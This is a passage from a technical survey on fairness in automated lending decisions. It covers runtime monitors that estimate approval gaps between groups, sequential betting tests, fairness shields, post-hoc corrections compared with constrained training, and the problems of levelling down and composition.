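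No single decision violates a limit on the approval gap, since any one refusal is compatible with equal approval rates. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied which rules a program can enforce by watching a system run and halting it at a violation. He showed that such a rule must judge each run by itself, and that every violation must occur at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. Theorists call this kind of rule a safety property. An example is "no application contains race", which a single application can violate.

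*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) studies rules about whole sets of runs. One such rule is that changing race never changes the decision, which is refuted by any two runs that differ only in race and end in different decisions. Another is a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs, and no single pair can refute it. The model's approval gap is like the average response time, but it also depends on probabilities. A model that approves half of each group could, by extraordinary luck, approve 100 members of group A in a row and refuse 100 members of group B. A finite record can therefore make it very hard to believe that the true gap is zero, but it cannot strictly refute that claim.

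A monitor can compute the gap in decisions already made exactly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reduce the problem to a sequence of coin tosses and point out that a monitor can compute the exact share of heads so far with one stored number and no assumptions about the coins. Similarly, "this year's approval rates must end within 5 points of each other" is a rule about a single run, so a fairness shield can enforce it by changing decisions. The monitor's conclusions become uncertain when it uses past decisions to draw inferences about the model, and therefore about future applicants.

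### From a stream of decisions to an interval

Most traditional runtime monitors are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and so cannot keep a count that grows without limit. According to Henzinger and colleagues, statistical properties such as fairness are beyond them. Their own monitors use registers, which store numbers. For the approval gap, four counters are enough: applicants and approvals in each group. After each decision, the monitor does the following:

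1. It adds the applicant, and the approval if there was one, to the counters for that group.
2. It divides approvals by applicants in each group and subtracts one rate from the other. The result is the running estimate.
3. It calculates the margin of error from the number of decisions so far and the chosen confidence level.
4. It outputs the estimate plus and minus that margin.

Suppose the lender's true approval rates are 56% and 44%, and the observed rates happen to match them. With the formula from the first section, 95% confidence and 100 decisions per group, the margin is 29.6 points. The interval runs from −17.6 to 41.6, so the monitor cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate. At 609 decisions per group, the margin falls to just under 12 points, and the interval no longer contains zero. At 1,789, it falls to just under 7, so the monitor can conclude that the gap exceeds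 5 points.

A monitor needs somewhat fewer decisions if it estimates the gap between the groups directly, instead of building an interval for each group and adding the errors. Henzinger and colleagues pair the first decision in one group with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and estimate the average difference. In the example, this reduces the counts to 513 and 1,506 pairs. The saving is larger for more complicated measures, where an older method adds up many separate errors.

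These counts assume that the observed gap equals the true one, but about half the time it will be smaller and the monitor will not raise an alert. To have a 95% chance of ruling out a zero gap, the lender needs about 1,176 decisions per group. To have the same chance of showing that the gap exceeds 5 points, it needs about 3,456. On the other hand, the original counts are conservative because they use Hoeffding's inequality. Under the same assumption, a textbook interval based on the normal distribution would require only about 132 and 387 decisions per group, although its 95% confidence level is only approximate.

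### Why constant checking needs wider intervals

All of these counts are for a single check whose timing is fixed in advance. If each of twelve monthly checks used fresh data and had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. With a pointwise sound monitor, the interval at any given moment has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap. With a uniformly sound monitor, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval from the first decision onwards contains it. They illustrate the difference with a fair coin that is tossed forever. An interval from Hoeffding's inequality is pointwise sound, but the probability that it is correct at every toss is zero, because a chance fluctuation eventually exceeds the margin.

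The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% allowance for error among all the checks, giving check number *t* a share proportional to 1/*t*². The shares add up to 5% even over an endless run. But this is wasteful, because the estimates after 5,000 and 5,001 decisions are nearly identical and hardly need separate allowances. A better method groups the checks into blocks, each several times longer than the last, and controls the error across a whole block at once. The formula that Cano and colleagues give for this method is

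ε = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / *t*),

where *t* is the number of decisions in the group and δ is its allowance for error, here 2.5%. The lender now needs about 2,756 decisions per group to rule out zero and 8,334 to show a gap above 5 points.

A lender can also compromise by checking once a month. If it plans for at most 60 checks and splits the 5% equally across those checks and the two groups, the counts are 1,178 and 3,460. The table converts these counts into time. The small lender decides on 100 applicants from each group per month, and the large one on 10,000.

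| When the monitor checks | What it has to show | Decisions per group | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at a time fixed beforehand | Gap is not zero | 609 | 6 months | 2 days |
| Once, at a time fixed beforehand | Gap exceeds 5 points | 1,789 | 18 months | 5 days |
| Monthly, for up to five years | Gap is not zero | 1,178 | 12 months | 1 month |
| Monthly, for up to five years | Gap exceeds 5 points | 3,460 | 35 months | 1 month |
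| After every decision | Gap is not zero | 2,756 | 28 months | 8 days |
| After every decision | Gap exceeds 5 points | 8,334 | 83 months | 25 days |

So constant checking suits the large lender, which would otherwise wait for the end of the month, but is a poor choice for the small one. The delay does not depend on the lender's size, though, when it is measured in people rather than time. By the time either lender has made 8,334 decisions about group B, it has refused about 1,000 people whom it would have approved at group A's rate.

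Detecting a gap takes longer when the groups differ in size. If group B makes up a tenth of the small lender's 200 monthly applicants, a single check needs about 13.5 months of data to rule out a gap of zero and 40 months to show that the gap exceeds 5 points.

### Betting against the model

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that allows constant checking without a formula for the interval. An imaginary sceptic starts with 1 dollar and bets on successive pairs of decisions, one from each group. After each pair,

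new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision in A − decision in B)),

where an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and the sceptic chooses the stake λ before seeing the pair. If the approval rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore look after every pair and raise the alarm on reaching 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole run.

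With approval rates of 56% and 44%, a good stake is 0.24. A pair in which only the member of A gets the loan multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.24, the reverse multiplies it by 0.76, and all other pairs leave it unchanged. At the average growth rate, the sceptic reaches 20 dollars after about 210 pairs. A sceptic who doesn't know which group has the higher approval rate can put half the money on each, which raises the number of pairs to about 260. To test whether the gap exceeds 5 points, the sceptic subtracts a tolerance of 5 points from every difference, and the number of pairs becomes about 750.

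These figures assume that the sceptic already knows the best stake. In practice the algorithm has to learn it from earlier pairs and will take longer. Even so, the figures are so far below 2,756 and 8,334 that much of the delay in the last two rows of the table must come from a cautious formula rather than constant checking itself. With this method the lender gives up the running interval, because the sceptic's wealth measures the evidence for a gap, not its size.

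As with certification before release, no method helps much when the true gap is close to the limit. With a true gap of 6 points and a limit of 5, the single check would take the large lender about nine months and the small one 73 years. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same problem in experiments where the auditor cannot watch live decisions and sends test cases to the model instead. After each answer, their procedure compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it. It stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other or the query budget runs out. For models near the tolerance, the budget often ran out before a verdict. Access to the model's scores sometimes cut the number of queries substantially, but helped little in these borderline cases. As the theory predicts, testing equal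 opportunity took more data than testing the approval gap. The stopping boundaries are working thresholds without an exact guarantee on errors, so a verdict from this procedure is weaker evidence than an alarm from the sceptic.

### FairMon

FairMon, the tool that Baumeister and colleagues published in September 2026, makes such monitors easier to write. The user states a requirement in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams that the researchers extended with operators for conditional probabilities. One line is then enough to make the monitor raise an alarm when the approval gap, the difference between two conditional probabilities, exceeds a threshold. The tool can use the full history or only a recent window, and it plots the values and alarms as they arise.

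The first test replayed data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The monitor compared groups by true-positive rate, which is the share of people who reoffended within two years that the program had rated as high-risk. It marked the periods in which the difference exceeded 10 points. The bias in COMPAS was already well known, so this was mainly a test of the language. The new operators cut the specification from 30 lines to 13.

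The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their content-moderation decisions to a public database. In the second test, FairMon processed the Google Play Store's reports for December 2025. The share of decisions made automatically stayed above 90% for Italian and English content all month. For German it fluctuated and often dropped below 80%, but it came close to 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The weekend pattern would fit this explanation, but the monitor receives only data on decisions and cannot confirm it. The figures also don't show that moderation was worse in any language.

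FairMon's alarms compare the estimate with the threshold and ignore its margin of error, so early alarms are unreliable. If a model approves half of each group, then after 50 decisions per group the observed gap will exceed 10 points 27% of the time. Users can reduce this problem by pulling estimates towards a value chosen in advance. The researchers' older specification for COMPAS, for example, starts each group's count at 50 out of 100. But these starting counts also shrink real gaps. After 50 decisions per group, a 12-point gap would appear as 4 points. A lender that wants to state how often its alarms are false would have to add one of the intervals described above.

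### Hidden and changing conditions

The intervals above assume independent applicants and fixed approval rates, and every monitor needs some assumptions. Cano and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to a lender that refuses everyone until some unknown date and approves everyone afterwards. Until that date, its record matches that of a lender that will never approve anyone, so no monitor can determine the long-run approval rate.

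An outside monitor also observes only part of what happens, often just the applicant's group and the decision. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for this situation. Successive decisions may depend on each other through something hidden. For instance, a lender might alternate between a generous and a strict policy, keeping each for a long time. A monitor that assumed independent decisions would observe one policy for months and report a narrow interval around the wrong long-run rate. The paper's monitor needs an upper bound on the mixing time, which is how long the system's starting state noticeably affects its behavior, and it widens its intervals accordingly.

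The resulting intervals can be too wide to be useful. In a simulated lending test from the later paper by Henzinger and colleagues, the safe bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps. After about 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value. Reducing the margin for the approval gap to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations. Most lenders don't need this monitor. If applicants arrive independently, approvals within each group behave like tosses of a single coin, even when credit scores are hidden. Simple counting then works, though someone has to justify the assumption of independence.

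A monitor has its clearest advantage over a training constraint when there is drift, because the constraint was applied before the drift began. How quickly the monitor detects drift depends on how much past data it includes. Suppose the small lender's gap is zero for two years and then jumps to 12 points. A single check on the average over the entire history would need about 15.5 months of new data to rule out a gap of zero, because the older data dilutes the change. A check that used only data from after the jump would need 6 months. Since nobody knows the date of the jump in advance, monitors use a sliding window, as FairMon can. A short window reacts quickly but holds too few decisions to reveal small gaps. The betting test can also handle drift, because the sceptic keeps adjusting the stake. Chugg and colleagues tried it on credit, census and insurance data and found that it still worked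 when retraining changed the model partway through.

A monitor can track a changing quantity without discarding old data if it is given the effect of each event on the population. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* does this for the difference between two groups' average credit scores. In its simulated bank, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one. The monitor estimates each group's initial average and adds all later changes. The paper compared a bank that only maximised its own reward with one that also gave eligible applicants in both groups equal chances of a loan. The bank that only maximised reward ended up with the smaller difference in scores. Earlier simulations had found the same effect, which arises because extra loans to people who then default lower their group's average. A constraint on each decision can therefore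 hold throughout while the groups' average scores diverge, and a monitor can detect that divergence. But the method requires knowing exactly how a default changes a group's average score, which a real lender rarely does.

A monitor run by an outside party also keeps working when the vendor updates the model. However, it is less independent if it relies on the lender for data. If the lender leaves out people whom its staff discouraged from applying, the monitor will underestimate the gap and give no sign that data is missing.

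### Estimated group membership

Lenders often have no record of race, so a monitor may have to work with estimates. A common substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from surname and address. (Meta uses estimated race in its advertising system.) For each group, the method multiplies two numbers taken from census data:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group).

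Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the other 30% to group A. An applicant with that surname lives in the north, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for A and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for B, so the probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.14 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 37%.

The monitor can then place each applicant in the likelier group, or count this one as 63% of a member of A and 37% of a member of B. Both methods can give wrong answers, and the error depends on how the model discriminates. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the monitor has only addresses, the groups are equally large and the true gap is 12 points. The gap may arise because the model approves 60% in the north and 40% in the south, as before. Or it may arise because the decisions follow group membership itself, with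 approval rates of 56% and 44% in both areas. The monitor would report:

| Source of the 12-point gap | Each applicant placed in the likelier group | Each applicant divided between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions follow the area | 20 points | 12 points |
| Decisions follow the group itself | 7.2 points | 4.3 points |

In the first row, the monitor places northerners in A and southerners in B, so it reports the gap between areas as if it were the gap between groups. In the second row, wrong guesses mix the groups and make them look more alike. A monitor that divides applicants between groups would then never report a gap above 5 points, however much data it collected, although the true gap is 12. Adding surnames improves the guesses and shrinks these errors but doesn't remove them. The margin of error doesn't include them, because it allows only for chance. The lender could find out how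 far off its estimates are by asking even a sample of applicants for their group.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the monitor also needs repayment outcomes. Cano and colleagues note that research usually assumes these become known whatever the decision, but a lender does not find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid can leave the difference in true-positive rates very uncertain. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each group. In A it approves 560, of whom 500 repay, and in B it approves 440, of whom 390 repay. If none of A's 440 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved 100% of the good borrowers in A. If all of them would have, it approved 500 out of 940, or 53%. For B, the range is 41% to 100%. The difference in true-positive rates could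 therefore be anywhere from 47 points in B's favour to 59 points in A's. More applications would not narrow this range, since they would bring more refusals with unknown outcomes.

The lender can fill the gap by approving a small random share of the people whom the model rejects. If it approves 5% of them, each one stands for 20 rejected applicants in the calculation. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues works with data collected this way, with known, unequal probabilities. But the lender has to accept more defaults, and because each of these borrowers counts 20 times, the estimates fluctuate more and detection takes longer.

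Even for approved applicants, the outcome comes late. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* assumes for simplicity that repayment or default follows immediately. On a three-year loan, the lender may not know the outcome until the final payment. The large lender can collect enough decisions to measure its approval gap within days, but it could wait three years for the outcomes it needs to measure equal opportunity, and by then it may have replaced the model.

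## Theory: when correcting decisions can replace constrained training

A monitor does not change the lender's decisions, so it cannot replace a constraint by itself. A correcting overlay can close a gap, but the lender may lose more good decisions than it would with constrained training. In one situation, it loses no more. In others, the corrected model does no better than random guessing, although constrained training on the same data would have worked well.

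### Separate cut-offs for each group

Many models produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. The simplest correction gives each group its own cut-off. Suppose the north-south lender receives 1,000 applications from each group and approves 560 in A and 440 in B. It can raise A's cut-off until the 60 lowest-scoring approved applicants fall below it, and lower B's until the 60 highest-scoring rejected applicants rise above it. Both groups then have 500 approvals. Unlike the random corrections described earlier, this method changes the least certain decisions, those with scores closest to the original cut-off.

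The same method works for equal opportunity. The lender sets each group's cut-off so that the same share of people who would repay are above it in every group. Equalized odds is harder because it requires two rates to match across groups, and one cut-off per group usually can't match both. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two cut-offs per group. Everyone above the higher one gets a loan, nobody below the lower one does, and those in between get one with a fixed probability.

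Randomness also helps when the overlay receives only the model's decisions and not its scores. The correction then consists of four probabilities: in each group, the chance of a loan for applicants whom the model approved and for those whom it rejected. Suppose half of each group would repay, both kinds of error are equally costly, and the model approves:

- in group A, 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default
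- in group B, 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default

The most accurate correction leaves B alone. In A, it approves six in seven of the applicants whom the model approved and two in seven of those whom it rejected:

- would repay: 6/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 10% = 80%
- would default: 6/7 × 20% + 2/7 × 80% = 40%

Equalized odds now holds, but only because the error rate in A has doubled from 15% to 30%, the same as in B. Under equalized odds, the group that the model predicts worst limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, since the lender can recover the loss by learning to predict that group better. In their case study of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity but only 80.2% under equalized odds.

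### When correction loses nothing

The best possible score is an applicant's true probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows, including the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the overlay has this score, the best corrected rule is as accurate as the best rule that any training procedure could find under the same limit. This holds for the approval gap, equalized odds and any other condition that depends only on groups, decisions and outcomes.

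The proof shows that an overlay with access to only the score and the group can imitate any rule that uses the whole application. For each applicant, the overlay does two things:

1. It draws a profile at random from among people with the same score and the same group.
2. It applies the other rule to that profile and gives the applicant the resulting decision.

Among people with the same score and group, the remaining details don't help predict who will repay, because the score already contains that information. The imitation therefore has the same approval and error rates in each group as the original rule. Individual applicants may receive different decisions, but none of the statistics in the limit change.

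The theorem has two conditions. One is that the overlay knows each applicant's group at the time of the decision. A constrained model doesn't need this. (Even a lender that records race may find that separate cut-offs count as disparate treatment.)

The other condition is an accurate score. Hardt and colleagues show how far the result weakens if the score is merely close to the best one. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1, then

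extra loss from correcting an imperfect score ≤ 2√2 × *d*.

*d* is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of people above it under the two scores, with repayers and defaulters in each group compared separately. If *d* is 1 percentage point, the extra error is at most 2.8 points, and if *d* is 5, it is at most 14. The lender can't calculate *d* because it doesn't know the best score. So the theorem gives it a reason to improve its score but no way to tell when the score is good enough. Hardt and colleagues recommend correction only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

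### When correction fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which correction destroys nearly all of a model's value. In lending terms, suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the lender knows only each applicant's group, A or B, and whether they have ever missed a payment. Both are very good predictors of repayment, but group membership is slightly better. Of those who would repay, 95% belong to A, and of those who would default, 95% belong to B. In both groups, 90% of those who would repay have a clean payment record, and 90% of those who would default do not.

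When the two signals disagree, group membership is correct more often. A model trained only for accuracy therefore ignores the payment record, approves all of A and rejects all of B, and is wrong 5% of the time. An overlay that receives this decision and the applicant's group gets no information from the decision that the group doesn't already provide. It can only give all members of A one chance of a loan and all members of B another. Equalized odds requires those chances to be equal, so everyone ends up with the same chance and half of the decisions are wrong. Constrained training could have found the rule "approve applicants with a clean record", which satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

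This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the overlay received a decision instead of a score. The model's best score would have taken four values:

| Applicant | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| Group A, clean record | 99% |
| Group A, missed payment | 68% |
| Group B, clean record | 32% |
| Group B, missed payment | 1% |

A cut-off of 80% for A and 20% for B approves exactly the applicants with a clean record, so correction does as well as constrained training when scores are available. A lender that plans to correct a model it buys should make sure the vendor supplies scores.

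A second example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that scores don't help if the model is too restricted. Suppose the lender wants a simple model that uses only one input. Training for accuracy selects group membership as that input, so the score has two values, one per group, and correction again gives everyone the same chance. Training under a constraint would have selected the payment record. The overlay has a score, but it is far from the best one. The lender could avoid this failure by withholding group membership from the model, but a close proxy for it could cause the same failure.

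Real models rarely ignore a strong predictor altogether, as the models in these examples do. But they don't meet the theorem's assumption either, because no lender can learn the best possible score exactly from finite data. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model can be reliably both accurate and non-discriminatory only if its training takes discrimination into account.

They also found a weaker criterion for which correction never loses anything, as long as the model is linear, can use all the inputs and minimises squared error. Equalized correlations requires that

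cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group).

Roughly, the criterion allows the score to be correlated with the group only as far as both are correlated with repayment. The overlay meets this criterion with a fixed formula that combines the score and the group. But the criterion doesn't generally imply equalized odds, so a lender could satisfy it and still approve a much larger share of the people who would repay in one group than in another.

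### Overlays that change the application

An overlay can also alter the application before it reaches the model. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, prove that altering applications can replace any correction of a yes-or-no output if there is one profile that the model always approves and another that it always rejects. The overlay submits the first profile to force an approval and the second to force a rejection. Under some further conditions, changing the inputs gives strictly better results than changing the outputs, because the overlay can use the whole application.

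In the payment example, such an overlay could enter "group A" for everyone with a clean record and "group B" for everyone else. The model would then make the same decisions as the constrained one. However, the overlay would determine each decision, and the vendor's model would only reproduce it. To design the overlay, the lender would need full applications linked to outcomes, and it could use the same data to train its own constrained model.

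### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Both correction and constrained training can go wrong if earlier decisions influenced the recorded outcomes. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) studies corrections for proprietary risk tools already in use. It includes a simulation of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Among students who would fail without a tutor, 60% of the minority group and 40% of the majority already had one. In the data, students who passed only because they had a tutor look the same as students who were never at risk.

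Suppose tutors prevent 80% of these students from failing, and a tool satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes, flagging 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded successes in both groups. With the simulation's other settings, the tool would flag 46% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 58% in the majority. If the district followed the tool, fewer minority students who need help would get it than before. Mishler and colleagues correct the tool using estimates of what would have happened without a tutor. These estimates require data on the other factors that influenced who got a tutor.

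### Constraining first and correcting afterwards

Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by training a model under a constraint on half of the data, then using the other half to design a correction for the remaining difference. They prove that if the first step leaves a difference of at most 5 points in the equalized-odds rates, an ideal correction can remove it while adding at most 5 points to the error rate. In the payment example, the first step would choose the payment record, so the overlay would have almost nothing to correct.

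The correction also makes the result more reliable, because the second step uses fresh data and sets only four probabilities. The amount of data it needs for a given limit therefore doesn't depend on how flexible the model is, unlike with constrained training alone.

The first step is the difficult one. Woodworth and colleagues prove that even a simplified version takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard kind of assumption about computational hardness. The reductions method avoids this by assuming that ordinary training software can find the best model in each round, though in practice the software does so only approximately.

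### How a fairness shield calculates its decisions

The corrections so far limit the gap on average, whereas a fairness shield must keep the gap within a limit in every run while minimizing the expected total penalty for overrides. Cano and colleagues compute the rule for when to override by working backwards from the end of the run.

Suppose a lender decides on 20 applicants, the final gap in approval rates between groups A and B may not exceed 10 percentage points, and each override carries a penalty of 1. After 19 decisions, the lender has approved 5 of 10 applicants in A and 4 of 9 in B. If the last applicant belongs to B, either decision keeps the gap within the limit. If the last applicant belongs to A, an approval would make the rates 54.5% and 44.4%, a gap of 10.1 points, so the shield must reject the applicant. If half of all applicants belong to A and the model approves 56% of those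 in A, the expected penalty at this stage is 0.5 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.28.

Now suppose that the lender has approved 6 of 10 in A instead. If the last applicant belongs to A, the gap will be 19.2 points after an approval and 10.1 after a rejection. Both exceed the limit, so the calculation assigns this situation an infinite penalty, and the shield overrides earlier decisions to make sure of never reaching it. For every earlier stage, the rule is:

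expected penalty now = average, over the possible next applicants, of the smaller of
- the expected penalty after following the model
- the penalty for this override plus the expected penalty after it

The approval gap depends only on four counts, which a monitor also keeps, and not on the order of past decisions. For a run of length *T*, the calculation therefore covers at most about *T*⁴ situations, instead of a number that grows exponentially with *T*. The calculation took about a second for 100 applicants. A run ten times as long could require 10,000 times as much work, so a large lender would probably have to divide its applicants into shorter runs.

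### What a shield guarantees

The shield's guarantee for a single run holds regardless of who applies, and training under a constraint cannot offer such a guarantee. If the designer misjudged how often each group would apply or how often the model would approve them, the shield overrides more decisions than necessary but still keeps the run within the limit.

Meeting the limit can require strange decisions. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants all belong to A and the limit is below 1 percentage point. If the last applicant belongs to B, B's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%, so the shield must have approved all 99 people in A or rejected all of them. Sequences this extreme are rare, but smaller imbalances have a milder effect of the same kind.

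Guarantees are also weaker when the lender makes decisions over successive periods. Suppose it receives 80 applications from A and 20 from B in the first quarter, and approves 70% of each group. In the second quarter it receives 20 from A and 80 from B, and approves 30% of each. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter. Over the half-year, however, the lender has approved 62 of 100 applicants from A and 38 of 100 from B, a gap of 24 percentage points.

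Cano and colleagues offer three designs for repeated periods. One uses the same shield in every period, and has a guarantee only if equal numbers from both groups apply in each period. Another keeps each group's approval rate between two fixed bounds, such as 50% and 60%. If both rates stay in that range every quarter, they also stay in it over the year. This requires a minimum number of applicants from each group, ten in this case. The third design recalculates the shield at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account, and also needs enough applicants from both groups. They tested the designs over ten periods of 50 applicants:

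| Design | Runs that met the condition for a guarantee | Runs within the limit on the approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same shield every period | 0% | 95.7% |
| Fixed bounds on each group's rate | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Recalculated every period | 100% | 100% |

The second design did worst because it stops intervening when a period has too few applicants from one of the groups. For equal opportunity, the recalculated shield met its condition in only about half of the runs, though every run stayed within the limit.

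Cano and colleagues tested shields on single runs, using four data sets on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. The models came from five training methods, four of which were designed to reduce discrimination. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit on the approval gap in 44% of cases and the limit on equal opportunity in 65%. With a shield, they never exceeded either limit. Much of the 44% may be due to chance, since each run had only 100 applicants. A shield also overrides decisions when the gap arises by chance, so some applicants lose a favourable decision even though the model treated the groups alike.

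With a limit of 10 points, the shields lowered accuracy by about 0 to 9 percentage points for the approval gap and by 2 to 60 for equal opportunity. One likely reason for the larger losses is that the shield must act before it is known whether the applicant would repay, so it has to allow for both possibilities. Losses tended to be smaller when training had already reduced the gap, which is another reason to combine the two approaches.

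### Levelling down and how to prevent it

In the tests, every override had the same penalty. That seems neutral, but it ignores whether the override helps or harms the applicant. For the lender with 560 approvals in A and 440 in B, there are many ways to reach a gap of zero:

| Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Reversed decisions | People who lose a loan | People who gain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
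| 560 | 560 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 500 | 500 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 440 | 440 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

Any common number from 440 to 560 requires 120 reversals. Minimising reversals therefore gives an overlay no basis for choosing the first row over the last, which is pure levelling down.

An overlay that maximises accuracy tends to choose the middle row. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that reversing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is least confident about it, and both groups have some decisions like this. Suppose the first reversal in each group reduces accuracy by 1 unit, the second by 2, and so on. Reversing 60 decisions in each group reduces accuracy by 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 3,660 units, while reversing all 120 in one group reduces it by 7,260. So the overlay takes loans away from 60 people in A because that reduces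 accuracy less than approving another 60 in B.

A constraint in training creates the same incentive. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of the Fairlearn library, which uses the reductions method, with three fairness criteria. Each time, the method closed the gap partly by improving the rate for the worse-off group and partly by lowering it for the better-off group. They point out that readers usually can't see this because reports give only the difference between the groups, not each group's rate.

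Whether the middle row is objectionable depends on the lender's budget. If it has money for exactly 1,000 loans, each rejection in A frees money for an approval in B. If it could fund all 1,120 loans in the first row, the 60 rejections in A help nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the second case, and their main example is screening for cancer risk. Suppose a model misses more future cancers among Black patients than white patients, and its developers have already improved detection for Black patients as far as they can. They could close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an unearned advantage, but argue that developers rarely consider whether such a justification applies.

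Their remedy is a minimum rate for every group. With a floor of 56% on approvals, the lender leaves A at 560 and raises B to 560, as in the first row of the table. A floor of 50% would add only 60 approvals in B and leave a gap of 6 points. The lender can also combine a floor for A with a limit on the gap. If A may not fall below 560 and the gap may not exceed 5 points, B needs at least 510 approvals, 70 more than before. A shield that keeps each group's approval rate between 56% and 61% also rules out levelling down and holds the gap within 5 points, provided at least 20 people from each group apply in every period.

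The borrowers added by a floor had lower scores, so more of them will probably default, which costs the lender money. With money for only 1,000 loans, the lender could not approve 56% of both groups. A default also damages the borrower's credit record, so approval does not benefit every applicant. A lender concerned about this could set the floor on the approval rate among people who would repay, but it would then need repayment data.

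### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

A lender that places an overlay on a constrained model has a system with two parts, and guarantees for the parts don't automatically carry over to the system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give a simple example. In group A, half of the people have a 100% chance of approval and the other half have a 50% chance. In group B, everyone has a 75% chance. Both groups have an average of 75%, so the gap is zero. Now suppose everyone applies to two lenders that use this same rule and make their random draws independently. The chance of getting at least one loan is:

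- Group A: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 87.5%
- Group B: 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%

Each lender has a gap of zero, but access to credit differs by 6.25 points. A second chance doesn't help people who were certain of approval the first time, and all of those people are in A.

In another of their examples, an employer advertises jobs equally to men and women, but sellers of household goods outbid it for the attention of new mothers. When the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement, it bids more for women in general. This restores equal rates for men and women, but the additional advertisements go to women without young children, and new mothers still don't see them. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal the problem.

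An overlay on a constrained model can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose training produces a perfect model, which approves exactly the 560 people in A and the 440 in B who would repay. This model satisfies equalized odds. If an overlay then brings both groups to 500 approvals, it rejects 60 people in A who would repay and approves 60 in B who would default. Among people who would repay, the approval rate is now 89% in A and 100% in B, so the decisions no longer satisfy equalized odds.

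The two parts can also conflict when they protect different groups. A constraint might have equalised approval rates between men and women within each race, while the overlay adjusts only for race. If women's scores in group A are closest to the cut-off, all 60 approvals that the overlay reverses could be women's. If 280 of the group's 500 women had been approved, their approval rate would fall from 56% to 44%.

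These conflicts are less likely if the overlay uses the same measure and the same groups as the constraint, as in the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues. Even so, the lender has to test the whole system's final decisions, because a certificate for the model covers only the model. If a loan officer can depart from the overlay's output, the test has to include the officer's decisions. Mishler and colleagues note that officials usually have wide discretion in how they act on a risk score, so correcting the score doesn't determine their decisions.

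## Experiments: constrained training against corrected outputs

In theory, correction loses nothing if the lender has the best possible score, but no lender has that score, so experiments are needed to measure how much correction loses in practice. Two large comparisons reached opposite conclusions, partly because the correcting overlay had different information in each.

### A comparison that favoured earlier intervention

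Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 variants of 13 methods. Some methods alter the data before training, which researchers call pre-processing. Others constrain the training, and three correct a finished model's decisions. The tests used three public data sets:

- Adult, from the 1994 US census, where the model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 and the protected attribute is sex
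- COMPAS, with 7,214 defendants, where the model predicts reoffending and the protected attribute is race
- German, with 1,000 credit applicants, where the model predicts credit risk and the protected attribute is sex

The experiments used 70% of each data set for training and the rest for testing. Methods that needed an ordinary model to start from used logistic regression.

Every method reduced the disparity it targeted, but the effects on other measures were unpredictable. The corrected models were on average 2 to 5% less accurate than models from interventions made earlier in the process with the same target. Islam and colleagues attribute this to corrections acting too late to use the rest of the application.

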